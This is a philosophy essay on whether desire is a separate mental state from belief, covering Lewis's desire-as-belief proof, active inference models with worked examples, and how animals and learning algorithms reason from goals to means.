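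Addiction poses the reverse problem, as when Amy strongly craves heroin but believes she has very little reason to take it. Gregory says that her weak desire may move her more than it should, or that a drive that isn't a desire may compel her. He thinks real addicts may be subject to both, along with an ordinary desire to avoid withdrawal.

These answers are consistent, but they imply that how far Sally and Amy act on their beliefs depends on something besides how strong they take their reasons to be. Humeans will say that this other factor is what they mean by the strength of a desire. Gregory can reply that Sally does want to stop, in the ordinary sense of "want", and he seems right, but then his theory explains what people want better than it explains what they do.

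Animals pose a similar problem, since a cat seems to want milk but not to have opinions about reasons. Gregory allows that some animals, perhaps chimpanzees, may have a minimal grasp of what a reason is, as a cat may have of what milk is. Simpler animals such as salmon may have only drives. That would fit Sterelny's picture of animal motivation, but it would also mean that many animals want things only in a loose sense.

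### Lewis's result

David Lewis tried to settle part of the dispute with a proof. His paper *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in a 1999 collection) begins with a department choosing between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is none of these things but is slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for Meane because you believe this would be good, all things considered. You seem to have acted on your belief and against your desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you had a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

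His opponent could say that this cold desire is just the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis therefore turned to decision theory, which gives numbers to beliefs and desires. Let C(A) be how confident a rational person is that A is true, from 0 to 1, and let V(A) be how strongly she desires A, on the same scale. Let A° be the proposition that A is good. The view he attacks is that, for every A,

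V(A) = C(A°)

In the theory Lewis uses, V(A) is an average. It takes all the ways in which A might come true and weights the value of each by how likely it is *given A*. If the person learns that A is true, these weights stay the same, because they assumed A already. So V(A) stays the same too. But the equation has to hold after she learns A as well as before, and by then her confidence in A° has become C(A° | A), her confidence in A° given A. It follows that

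C(A° | A) = V(A) = C(A°)

A and A° must be independent, so that learning that A is true does not change her confidence that A is good. They must also stay independent whatever she learns next, but some things she could learn would make them dependent.

Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident that Meane will get the job, 50 per cent confident that it would be good if Meane got it, and treats the two as independent. A reliable colleague then tells her only that at least one of these is true. This rules out one of four equally likely possibilities, and she spreads her confidence evenly over the other three.

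| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her confidence in A is now 2/3, and so is her confidence in A°. If they were still independent, her confidence in both would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, but it is 1/3, so they are no longer independent. Given that Meane gets the job, the chance that this is good is still 1/2, so V(A) is still 1/2. Her confidence that it would be good has risen to 2/3, so the equation fails.

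Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain that the 1988 proof used more complicated algebra, and that Lewis gave this simpler argument in a 1996 sequel. They add that making desire and belief only nearly equal, or merely proportional, doesn't help, because the gap can be large. Lewis also thought it didn't matter whether his opponent spoke of a necessary connection or of states that are "at once beliefs and desires", since the numbers have to match in either case.

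### The versions that escape

Huw Price's reply was to change the equation to

V(A) = C(A° | A)

On this version, a person desires A as much as she expects it to be good *if it happens*. This is plausible even without the proof. Whether I want a friend to take a job abroad should depend on how good the job would be if she took it, since her taking it would be a sign that it was good. In the hiring example, Price's version gives 1/2 both before and after the colleague speaks, and the contradiction disappears.

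Lewis did not claim to refute this. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis argued that Price's equation means that each person desires A to the extent that she expects something objectively good to happen if A does. Rational people with the same beliefs would then all want the same things. Lewis called this "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", because he wanted to argue against a form that let such people differ in their desires. Campbell thinks Price could reply that the standard of goodness may vary between people. The outcome of this dispute hardly matters to whether desire has to be separate from belief, because each person's beliefs would fix her desires on either reading.

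Campbell also thinks that the original equation survives. He argues that if it is true, a person's confidence that A is good must already be a conditional confidence that something good happens given A. In that case, Lewis was wrong to treat A and A° as two separate propositions that an update could affect differently. But Lewis had argued elsewhere that no proposition's probability can always equal a conditional probability, which would mean that there could be no such proposition as A°. Campbell answers that philosophers still dispute this earlier argument, so his defence is less secure than Price's.

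Others question the update, because what the colleague says mixes a fact about hiring with a judgement of value. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the equation can hold for purely factual propositions if facts and values are independent and the person learns only facts. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, also doubts that every proposition is something a person could learn by itself. But it is easy to imagine a colleague who says exactly this and no more. For such cases, Bradley and List also reply that when the truth of A is evidence about its value, there is no reason to insist that learning A leaves the desire for it unchanged.

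*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects that assumption. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, the desirability of A moves toward a neutral point as A becomes certain. Socrates similarly claims in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not already have. Yet the paper finds that dropping the assumption does not save the simple equation, because every version with just two levels of goodness still fails. It instead defends a link between desire and *expected* goodness, where the content of a claim about value can shift as beliefs change.

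Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. If a party has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, her desire to go should have strength 3. This is consistent with decision theory, but Broome thinks Humeans should accept it too, so it is no evidence that a desire is a belief. Williams notes that the proposal is also limited because it starts from beliefs about how good complete outcomes would be. It therefore gives no direct role to the kind of belief that seems to move people, such as the belief that it would be good to give this money to charity.

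Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" depend on the person's state of mind. If "A is good" means roughly "I approve of A", then it stands for a different proposition once her attitudes change, and the proof no longer has one fixed proposition to apply to. The drawback is that two people who argue about whether Meane's appointment would be good may each be reporting their own approval and not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit think such people can still have something to discuss if they assume that their minds work alike and that a difference means one of them has gone wrong, but this is less than McDowell wanted from moral knowledge.

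Lewis's proof does not apply to McDowell, who does not equate degrees of desire with degrees of belief, or to a besire theorist who claims only that some judgements motivate. Gregory sets the proof aside in his paper. His theory ties the strength of a desire to how strong the person takes her reason to be, not to how confident she is that she has one, so it does not imply the simple equation. But Lewis extended his result to goodness that comes in degrees, and a person can be unsure how strong her reasons are. To say how strongly she should then desire something, Gregory would need a rule like Price's or Broome's.

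## The view that desires are a kind of prediction

In Gregory's theory, a desire is a belief about reasons, which a cat may be unable to form. Predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy, requires less sophisticated abilities. According to these theories, the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses are about to deliver, and perceiving and acting are both ways to reduce the errors in those predictions. Some supporters conclude that a desire is just one of these predictions.

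Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, briefly explain how this is supposed to work. Higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower areas, and the lower areas send back the mismatch, or prediction error. The brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction. If a woman expects an umbrella in her closet but sees an empty hook, she stops expecting it there. The brain can also reduce the error by keeping the prediction and changing the world to match it. When she reaches for the closet door, her brain predicts the sensations she would have if her hand were already on the handle, and reflexes move her arm until the sensations match. Researchers call this process active inference, though many now use the name for the whole theory.

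Whether the prediction changes or the arm moves depends on precision, the weight that the brain gives to the prediction compared with the evidence against it. The arm moves if the prediction has more weight.

One kind of state therefore seems to serve as both belief and desire. On this theory, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of this work, wrote in a 2020 paper with the philosopher Andy Clark and a third author that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions", a line that Yon and colleagues quote. Both sides call this picture of the mind a desert landscape because it contains so few kinds of mental state.

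Unlike the hen's food call, the woman's prediction describes and directs the same thing, her hand on the handle. This is nearly the state Michael Smith called incoherent. The prediction avoids that incoherence because its precision determines whether, at any given time, it is revised to fit the evidence or moves the arm. But this also means it can't do both at once.

### The hand and the mug

Clark defended the reduction in *Beyond Desire?* (2020). Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum write in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024) that Clark treats a desire as a prediction of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. On this view, someone who wants coffee predicts the taste of it. Since she isn't tasting coffee, the prediction is wrong, and she corrects the error by making coffee. How strongly a desire moves her depends on the precision of the prediction.

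Yon and colleagues object that a single state can't both register that a person's hand is at their side and set the goal of having it around a mug. For the prediction "my hand is on the mug" to move the arm, the brain has to give little weight to signals that the hand is still at the person's side, since they would otherwise correct the prediction. People should therefore be poor at perceiving their own movements until they have finished them. Yet someone reaching for a mug can notice an unexpected disturbance and adjust mid-reach.

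This is a good objection to a single prediction about the present. Clark could reply that the brain holds many predictions at many levels, and Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish belief from desire. He could also say that the prediction is about the future. "My hand will be on the mug in a second" is compatible with seeing my hand by my side now, just as Millikan's woman can intend to be at her neighbour's at noon while knowing where she is at ten. But a prediction about the next second isn't in error yet, so the theory needs to add something to explain why the prediction moves the arm now.

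Yon and colleagues also cite evidence from psychiatry. People with a drug addiction can feel a strong compulsion to take the drug even when they expect no pleasure from it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. This evidence is less decisive, because a supporter of Clark's view can say that the addicted person has two predictions, "I will take it" and "I won't enjoy it", which differ in content rather than in kind. The supporter would still have to explain why the first prediction drives action while the second only provides information, and that is much of what people mean by the difference between a desire and a belief.

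### Why not stay in a dark room?

If the brain's only task is to reduce prediction error, a dark and silent room seems an ideal place to live. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, a philosophy blog post, describes an imaginary creature drawn to quiet corners where its "sad, simple predictions – of darkness and silence and lack of food" all come true. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to David Mumford, who compared perfect prediction to Nirvana in 1992 and did not mean it as an objection.

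The usual answer is that an animal is born with some predictions, including that it will have a full stomach, enough water and a body temperature of about 37°C. As it sits in the dark and grows hungry, its prediction of a full stomach produces more and more error, which the animal can remove only by leaving to eat. Junker and colleagues call this version of the theory optimistic because the animal predicts whatever would be good for it.

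The answer works only if evidence cannot weaken the expectation. An animal that has gone hungry all week has good evidence that its stomach is usually empty, yet it must keep expecting a full one. This expectation persists despite contrary evidence from the senses and leads the animal to bring about what it expects, which is almost exactly how Michael Smith described a desire. Even if we call it a prediction, it still differs from the woman's belief about the closet, which she gives up when she sees the empty hook.

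Friston gives a more general answer, the free energy principle, which holds that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it had a model of its surroundings and acted to improve the fit. A creature that starved in a dark room would not keep itself in existence. But the principle is meant to cover bacteria and trees as well as brains, so it explains little about what makes a person leave the room. Klein thinks the principle may avoid the dark room problem only by becoming a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms. He thinks the proposals that do describe a mechanism either conflict with the evidence or require more computation than any brain could perform.

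In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Klein bases a further argument on Lewis's remark that "Any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief. Junker and colleagues illustrate the argument with a thirsty woman whose behaviour comes from the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If ordinary evidence could change this prediction, a long spell of thirst would count against it, and she might stop looking for water. So the prediction must resist evidence. But when she learns that the tap water is contaminated, she ought to change it at once. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need one for everything else that might make drinking a bad idea. A Humean can say that she now wants bottled water more than tap water and that her other beliefs haven't changed.

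A defender of this view might shorten the list by making the prediction more general, such as "when I am thirsty, I drink something safe". This accounts for contaminated water, because whether the water is safe is a question of fact. But it does not explain how someone comes to dislike a dish after one mouthful. She has learned what it tastes like and has also stopped wanting it. A rule for revising predictions in light of evidence explains only what she learned.

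Klein also doubts that doing everything with predictions is as efficient as it looks. In *Predictive Processing* (2020), he describes someone who opens the front door and sees an elephant. The higher areas of her brain receive only the error in their prediction. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, they will need many guesses to arrive at an elephant. If it specifies the whole difference between the prediction and the elephant, it carries as much information as a description of the elephant would, so the brain might as well have sent the description. Klein grants that error signals are efficient for some tasks, including learning from reward. The argument weakens one reason for wanting to do without desires, but it doesn't show that they are separate from beliefs.

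### How active inference scores a plan

In 2015 Friston and others published a version of the theory in which an agent compares plans before it acts. The agent has two probability distributions over what it might observe. One, *q*, gives the probability of each observation if the agent follows a certain plan. The other, *c*, represents its preferences by giving high probability to the observations it prefers. The agent scores each plan by a quantity called expected free energy:

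G = Σ *q*(o) × log₂(*q*(o) / *c*(o)) + Σ *q*(s) × H(s)

The first sum, over the possible observations o, measures risk, meaning how far the predicted observations diverge from the preferred ones. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The second sum is over hidden states s, which are situations the agent may be in but can't observe directly. H(s) is how uncertain the agent would be about its next observation even if it knew it was in s. It is 1 bit if the observation would be as unpredictable as a fair coin toss and 0 if the agent could be sure of it. The average of H(s) is the plan's ambiguity.

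A lower score is better. As Krupnik (2025) explains in *Born to act*, the logarithm of a plan's probability is proportional to minus its score. In the simplest case, adding one bit to a plan's score halves its probability relative to the alternatives.

Suppose a hungry woman is sitting in a dark room. Her preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. If she stays, she is certain to be hungry. If she goes to the kitchen, she has a 3 in 4 chance of being fed once she is there.

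| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Staying is perfectly predictable, so its ambiguity is zero, but its risk is high because she predicts an outcome that her preferences make unlikely. The difference of 2.38 bits makes going to the kitchen about five times as likely as staying, a probability of 84 per cent.

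Suppose she is fasting, so her preferences give 0.9 to being hungry and 0.1 to being fed. Her predictions about the room and the kitchen are the same as before. Staying now scores 0.15 and going scores 2.53, so she stays with 84 per cent probability. As with the umbrella, the same information leads to a different action when the preference changes.

However, *c* does not simply measure how much she wants each thing. Suppose she has the first set of preferences and can choose between a certain meal and a trip to a cupboard that has a 9 in 10 chance of being stocked. If the cupboard is stocked she will be fed, and if it is bare she will be hungry. The certain meal scores 0.15. The cupboard scores 0, because its odds match her preferences exactly and each hidden state leaves no doubt about what she would observe. She therefore slightly favours the cupboard, even though it might leave her hungry.

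Supporters can explain this as curiosity, because she would find out whether the cupboard is stocked. The formula also equals the average of −log₂ *c*(o), which is low for plans that are likely to bring what she prefers, minus the information that the plan would give her about hidden states. For the cupboard, both terms are 0.47 bits, so they cancel. If her preference for being fed rises to 0.99, the certain meal has the lower, and so better, score, at 0.01 against 0.21 for the cupboard. A strong enough preference can therefore outweigh the curiosity, but under the formula information always counts in a plan's favour, as food does.

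Seeking information is useful in a maze that Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Active Inference*, a paper about measuring agency in AI systems. One arm of the maze contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and either arrangement is equally likely. An agent that enters an arm has to stay there, but it can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. The researchers let the agent look only one step ahead, so it could not plan to read the cue and then fetch the cheese. It should still visit the cue first, because doing so brings one bit of information, whereas entering an arm brings none. They suggest that an agent might do better to seek information only about observations it has preferences about, such as cheese and shocks, so that its curiosity would depend partly on what it wants.

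### Has the separation vanished or moved?

The hungry woman's two distributions look much like a belief and a desire. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) argue that they are a belief and a desire, at least in models of decisions, which contain terms for what the agent wants and how strongly it wants it. In models of movement control, by contrast, a prediction about the arm sets off the reflexes that fulfil it. Such a model need not contain a desire, but ordinary psychology doesn't require one either, since nobody has a separate desire for each muscle contraction. Smith and colleagues also simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and they think the mathematics can separate a drive for information from a drive for reward more finely than everyday talk of desire does.

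This answers part of Yon and colleagues' objection. The prediction that moves the hand toward the mug may well be a single state with two functions, but the person decided to have coffee by comparing what she expected with what she preferred. Yon and colleagues had suggested that models of future actions might restore the distinction between beliefs and desires, but thought that doing so would partly defeat the aim of explaining everything by the reduction of error.

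The theory's supporters often describe these models as if they contained only beliefs. In a 2022 textbook that Junker and colleagues quote, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that the approach "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution, and that it leaves open whether the distribution has to match the world or the world has to match the distribution. Millikan's grocery list could likewise serve as an inventory or a shopping list. The distribution *c* works like a shopping list because the agent uses it to choose plans and does not correct it when the world turns out differently.

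Junker and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. In the standard models, the agent stores what it learns about its surroundings in two tables of probabilities and its preferences in a third. As it explores, the first two come to predict blue everywhere, but the third still gives red a higher probability. It is much simpler to say that the agent believes it will see blue and wants to see red than to treat the third table as another expectation, about what a creature like this usually sees. On that reading, the agent would expect both blue and red, and the conflict would remain however much blue it saw.

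Storing beliefs and preferences in separate tables is not enough to keep them distinct, though. Sajid and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an agent could learn its preferences in the same way as its beliefs, by counting what it observes. Junker and colleagues imagine this agent in an Italian village, ordering at random from the only menu. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, so it learns a preference for spaghetti, orders it more often, and ends up eating nothing else. How the food tastes has no effect on what it learns. In one of the simulations by Sajid and colleagues, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

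The agent in the village comes to want whatever it expects, so it loses most of the benefit of keeping desires and expectations separate. Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need their own learning rule, based on how good an outcome is as well as how often it occurs. They think such a rule could come from models of learning from reward, but the theory would then no longer explain everything by one process. This seems right, and it means that the separation still exists within the formalism only in models where evidence can change what the agent expects without changing what it prefers in the same way.

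More recent papers differ on how to describe the result. Wilson and colleagues write that active inference "explicitly preserves" the structure of belief and desire, since an agent can believe it is in one state while preferring an observation it has not yet had. Friston co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 statement that there is no essential difference between belief and desire.

*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) likewise treats beliefs and preferences as distinct components, but lets each influence the other. Its agents can have preferences about their own beliefs as well as about what they observe, and changing a belief has a cost that grows with the size of the change. Such an agent might keep a comforting belief that the evidence no longer supports. Humeans can accept this, since it is still possible to have the belief without the preference, or the preference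 without the belief. But the agent's beliefs are less purely indicative, because they depend partly on what it would like to be true.

Krupnik argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. Bacteria move toward or away from chemicals automatically, which Krupnik thinks requires no desire. On this view, only an animal that can delay acting and feel how things are going for it can have desires. Desire in its most general form is a conscious expectation of feeling better, which raises or lowers the agent's confidence in particular plans. A person who wants a candy therefore fundamentally wants to feel better.

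Krupnik applies this to someone who is hungry, finds the refrigerator empty and decides to wait until lunch. She can no longer expect to feel better soon, so her brain revises that expectation. Krupnik describes the revision as "predicting/desiring" a temporary drop in how she feels. She does predict the drop, but most people would say that she is putting up with it and does not want it. To say so, they need both "predict" and "want", which Krupnik's model treats as one state.

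## How much separation does reasoning from goals to means require?

In *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning*, Papineau (2001) describes what he thought when he woke one morning. He needed a haircut and would have no other chance for two weeks. The barber down the road would want to talk about philosophy, so he decided on a barber in Camden Town. The London underground would be crowded, but it was a nice day and the walk would take only 20 minutes, so he had better put his shoes on.

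His need for a haircut might be a desire in Smith's sense, a belief about reasons (as Gregory holds), or a kind of prediction. Whichever it is, he combined it with information he had probably picked up for other purposes. He could also have used the fact that the trains are crowded in the morning to plan a trip to a museum. If the Camden barber had been closed, he could have kept the goal and looked for a third barber.

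A creature whose information came with a response attached could do neither of these things. Chappell (2005), in *What Behaviour is About*, puts the point in terms of the ant that carries out corpses. The ant does not distinguish "here is a corpse" from "get rid of it", and this "leaves no room for practical reasoning". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasoning to a means combines a goal with information about what leads to it.
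2. A creature can do this only if the same information could serve other goals, and the same goal could draw on other information.
3. A state that fuses a cue with a response allows neither.
4. So a creature that has only such states cannot reason about how to reach its goals.

We have reason to count a goal and a piece of information as two states only if one can change, or combine with a different state, while the other stays the same. This answers a possible objection to Premise 2, that a creature might in principle have a goal and a piece of information that only ever work together. Such a pair would do exactly what one fused state does, so we would have no reason to count it as two.

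The argument requires that goals and information can vary independently, but not that they are different kinds of state. Gregory could accept the whole argument, because a belief that there is reason to get a haircut is still different from the belief about the trains. Someone who thinks desires are predictions could accept it too, provided that the predictions that set goals are separate from those that track the facts.

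Papineau, in *Human Minds*, rejects premise 3 of the argument because he thinks animals can draw inferences using information they hold only as tendencies to act. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, accepts only a weak form of premise 2, which requires information to serve other goals within one area of life. Millikan rejects the picture of reasoning in premise 1 because she thinks people search for a way to act rather than simply putting two premises together.

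### Two hundred rules or thirty items

Suppose an animal meets 20 kinds of situation and has ten goals, and the best thing to do depends on both. If it has a fused rule for every combination, it needs 20 × 10 = 200 rules. If it represents situations and goals separately, it needs 20 + 10 = 30 items, plus one general procedure for combining them. An eleventh goal would require 20 more fused rules, but only one more item if situations and goals are represented separately.

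The figure of 30 slightly understates what the second animal needs, because its procedure also has to draw on knowledge of what leads to what. If getting food in a forest had nothing in common with getting food on a beach, and the same were true of every other combination of goal and situation, the animal would need 200 separate facts and would save nothing. It saves something only because many facts hold across situations and goals. For example, climbing a tree brings an animal closer to whatever is in the tree, whether that is fruit, a nest or a place to hide.

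The count also doesn't show that the animal with 200 rules would behave any worse. The two animals could act identically in those 200 cases, and an observer could tell them apart only by giving them a new goal or situation. Hurley dismisses worries about look-up tables as "biologically irrelevant", and the number of rules needed may be one reason to agree. Natural selection or learning would have to supply each rule separately, and an animal that had to fail a few times before acquiring each one might not survive to complete the table.

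### The primate and the apples

Papineau describes a primate that shakes apples from trees when it is hungry and throws any apples within reach at predators when it is threatened. One day a predator appears when no apples are on the ground. The primate ought to shake the tree and throw what falls, but it does not.

On Papineau's view, the primate already has the information it needs. Its tendency to shake trees when hungry represents the fact that shaking produces apples, because the tendency does its job only if shaking does produce them. In the same way, its tendency to throw apples when in danger represents the fact that thrown apples repel predators. But the primate has each fact only as a tendency that a particular drive triggers. Danger triggers throwing but not shaking, so the primate cannot combine the two facts. If some of its ancestors had shaken trees when predators appeared, natural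 selection could have added that tendency too. The primate might also do this by accident and learn from its success. In both cases, an animal must first do the right thing by luck, before any animal does it for a reason.

This primate is more sophisticated than the ant. It even passes Papineau's own test for decoupled representation, because when it sees an apple, it eats it if hungry and throws it if threatened. It keeps what it perceives separate from what it wants but still fails at a two-step inference, so this degree of separation is not enough. The primate would also have to keep its knowledge of what leads to what separate from its tendencies to act.

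Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition*, took something like this to be a general limit on animals. He proposed that they use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach the same end. In *Human Minds* he starts from a stricter limit, on which they must also have used the means for that end in the same circumstances, and he gives a counterexample to it. A dog that has often heard a bell before being fed will approach when it hears the bell alone, if it is hungry. It may be the first dog in its line ever to gain anything by approaching at the sound of a bell. Papineau describes it as drawing an inference:

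Bells are followed by food.

Approaching food leads to eating.

So approaching when the bell sounds leads to eating.

Almost all animals can learn associations between stimuli in this way, so almost all can behave in some new ways. But the dog only applies an old means in a new circumstance, because it or its ancestors had already found that approaching leads to eating. The primate has a harder task, because it has to use shaking for an end that shaking has never served.

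Papineau thinks that ordinary learning is enough even for this. If so, the wider limit fails too. Just as an animal comes to value a landmark on its way to food, the primate may come to want apples at hand because having them precedes eating. It may then learn to shake trees when it wants apples at hand. If the sight of a predator also makes it want them, it will shake the tree the first time it sees a predator and has none. He gives the same explanation of how rats in an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson found a new use for something they had learned. He thinks the rats do make an inference, but by deriving one complex tendency from two simpler ones, without any sentence-like record of the facts.

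This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that inference requires sentences in the head, but it is a weaker objection to premise 3. The primate now succeeds because it has acquired a goal, having apples to hand, that either hunger or danger can trigger and any way of getting apples would satisfy. This gives its goals the kind of independence premise 2 requires, but its information is still tied to its own shaking. It could not use the fact that shaking brings down apples to work out that it should stop a rival from shaking the tree above its sleeping infant.

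Learning by watching has the same limit. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) gives an example in which the wind moves a branch and some fruit falls. An animal that learns associations will expect fruit the next time the wind blows. An animal that learns from reward may happen to shake a branch, and will then do it again. A third animal could see the fruit fall and realise that it can move the branch itself.

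Godfrey-Smith explains why an association cannot replace this last step. An animal that had learned only that lever presses predict food would expect food after a press. But pressing is its own action, so it would have to wait for a press to occur. A conditional belief is different because "if I pressed this, food would come" concerns an action the animal has not taken. Papineau considered whether learning about means from observation might be what sets humans apart, but gave up the idea because of experiments on Japanese quail.

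### Three ways to store what is learned

Researchers who design learning programs also have to decide what to store separately, and simple examples show what each choice costs. Suppose that an animal chooses every day between a dish of cheese on the left and a dish of water on the right. If it has only cached values, it has a score of 10 for going left and 6 for going right. Then the cheese goes bad, and tasting it is worth −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each taste moves the score a tenth of the way toward −5:

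10 + 0.1 × (−5 − 10) = 8.5

8.5 + 0.1 × (−5 − 8.5) = 7.15

7.15 + 0.1 × (−5 − 7.15) = 5.94

The animal needs three bad tastes before it switches to the water. At a learning rate of 0.5 it would need only one, but no learning rate would let it switch without any. If the same cheese made it ill somewhere else, its score for going left would still be 10, because nothing connects that score with cheese.

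The delay is longer when the reward is further away. Suppose each dish is at the end of a corridor behind a door, and the animal updates each score using only the score for the next step. The score for the left door then follows the score for the left corridor, which follows the taste. With the same numbers, the animal goes to the bad cheese 11 times before its score for the left door drops below 6.

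An animal with a model and separate goals stores the fact that the left door leads to a corridor with cheese separately from how much cheese is worth. Once it learns, in the maze or anywhere else, that cheese is worth −5, it compares −5 with 6 and takes the right door on its next visit. This can take a lot of computation, because with four possible actions at each step, there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, ten-step sequences it might consider. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off. With enough time, an agent can use a model to answer almost any question about the future, whereas stored answers are quick to use but cover only certain questions.

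They pay most attention to a method that falls between these two, the successor representation. For each place, the animal stores how much time it can expect to spend in every other place afterwards, with later visits counting for less. It keeps a separate record of what each place is worth now, and combines the two when it has to choose:

value of a place = Σ (expected future visits to each place × what that place is worth)

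If we ignore the discount for later visits, the left door leads to one visit to the cheese, so its value is 1 × 10 = 10. When the cheese goes bad, its value becomes 1 × −5 = −5, and the animal takes the right door at once. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) attributes this quick adjustment to keeping reward separate from the record of where things lead.

A change of layout is harder for the successor representation to handle. Suppose the cheese is good again, but someone has rebuilt the maze so that the left corridor leads to the water and the right corridor to the cheese. The animal learns this when a researcher puts it directly into each corridor. An animal with a model would combine this with what it knows about the doors and take the right-hand door next time. The successor representation has no record of the individual steps. Its entry for the left door is a total that still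 includes a visit to the cheese, and the animal can correct it only by going through that door again, probably several times.

The primate's problem separates the three methods in a similar way.

| What the animal stores | The cheese goes bad | The corridors change | A predator comes and there are no apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Switches after several bad tastes | Relearns over several trips | Does not shake |
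| Successor representation | Switches at once | Relearns over several trips | Does not shake |
| Model plus separate goals | Switches at once | Switches at once | Shakes, if it can apply what it knows to the new case |

The successor representation fails in the last column because it records where the animal's usual behaviour has led. The primate has always shaken the tree when hungry and then eaten the apples, so its record for shaking includes apples and a full stomach but no retreating predator. However much the primate now values safety, this does not raise the value it assigns to shaking.

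Even with a model that separates goals from information, the primate can solve its problem only if the information comes in pieces it can recombine. In the standard theory, a model gives the probability of moving from one whole situation to another. If the primate stored "hungry, under a tree, shake: apples" as a single entry, it would have no entry for shaking a tree under threat, and the model would not help it. It has to store the effect of shaking in a form that leaves out whether it was hungry at the time.

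An animal can gain some of this flexibility with even less. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reward Bases* that animals keep a separate cached score for each type of reward and weight the scores by their current needs. Suppose a thicket scores 9 for food and 1 for water, while a pond scores 2 for food and 8 for water. If hunger has a weight of 1 and thirst a weight of 0.2, the thicket is worth 9.2 and the pond 3.6. If the weights are swapped, the thicket is worth 2.8 and the pond 8.4. The animal can therefore change its destination as soon as its needs change, without knowing what leads where.

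This also takes much less memory than a successor representation. In one example, a grid of 36 squares with three types of reward, a successor representation has 36 × 36 = 1,296 entries, while three sets of scores have only 36 × 3 = 108. But the animal can adjust only to changes that its categories allow for. If cheese turns bad and other foods stay good, an animal with a single score for food has to relearn by tasting. It has separated its needs from one another and from its learned scores, but it still cannot distinguish between foods that meet the same need.

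### Reasons that work in only one place

Hurley thinks philosophers demand too much recombination of goals and means. Suppose a monkey has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, and infers that A dominates C without having seen the two together. It uses this information sensibly for several different ends. The same monkey may be unable to infer that tree A has more fruit than tree C from knowing that A has more than B and B more than C. Evolution could have given monkeys this form of inference for social life, where it was most useful, but not the general ability. Hurley offers the case only as a possibility, but it shows that goals and means can recombine freely within one area of life and not across areas. She calls such areas "islands of practical rationality".

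On this view premise 2 is true if it means that the information must be able to serve *some* other goals, and false if it means any goal at all. This seems right, because the stronger version would disqualify people, who also reason unevenly. Hurley mentions the claim that people detect violations of a conditional rule far more reliably when a violation means cheating on a social agreement than when the rule has the same logical form but no social meaning. If uneven performance does not show that people cannot reason, it does not show that monkeys cannot either. But then the argument's conclusion is about degrees, and an animal may be able to reason about its rivals but not about its food.

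Hurley's discussion of thermostats raises a different problem, which is that separation does not guarantee reasoning. A thermostat has a target and a reading, and either can change without the other. If the room is at 18°C, the thermostat turns the heating on when the target is 20°C and leaves it off when the target is 16°C. Any reading can be combined with any target, yet nobody thinks that a thermostat reasons about how to warm a room.

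Hurley says this is because a thermostat cannot make a mistake. If it turns the heating off too early, its dispositions don't settle whether it was pursuing 20 degrees badly or some lower temperature well. She thinks an animal's more complex forms of control, together with an evolutionary history that gives them functions, can settle what it is pursuing, though she admits she has no conclusive argument. Another, plainer difference is that the thermostat never considers turning on the heating before it does so. It compares the reading with the target, but its response to the difference is as fixed as the chick's response to the hen's call.

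### Trial and error in the head

Considering an action before taking it is central to Millikan's *Styles of Rationality*. The paper compares practical reasoning with a search for a proof, and this comparison fits the morning of the haircut better than the practical syllogism does. The nearest barber came to mind first but was rejected because of his conversation. The barber in Camden Town was acceptable. Taking the train there was rejected, but walking was acceptable. Someone could write out the result afterwards as a neat series of premises, but most of the reasoning consisted of finding options and rejecting them.

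As Springle explains, Millikan thinks that only humans can carry on this search using facts about things they cannot currently perceive, and that to do so they must notice when such facts contradict each other. If Papineau had remembered that it was Sunday and that the Camden barber closed on Sundays, he would have seen the conflict with his plan before he set out, whereas a creature that could not notice such contradictions would discover the problem only when it reached the barber's.

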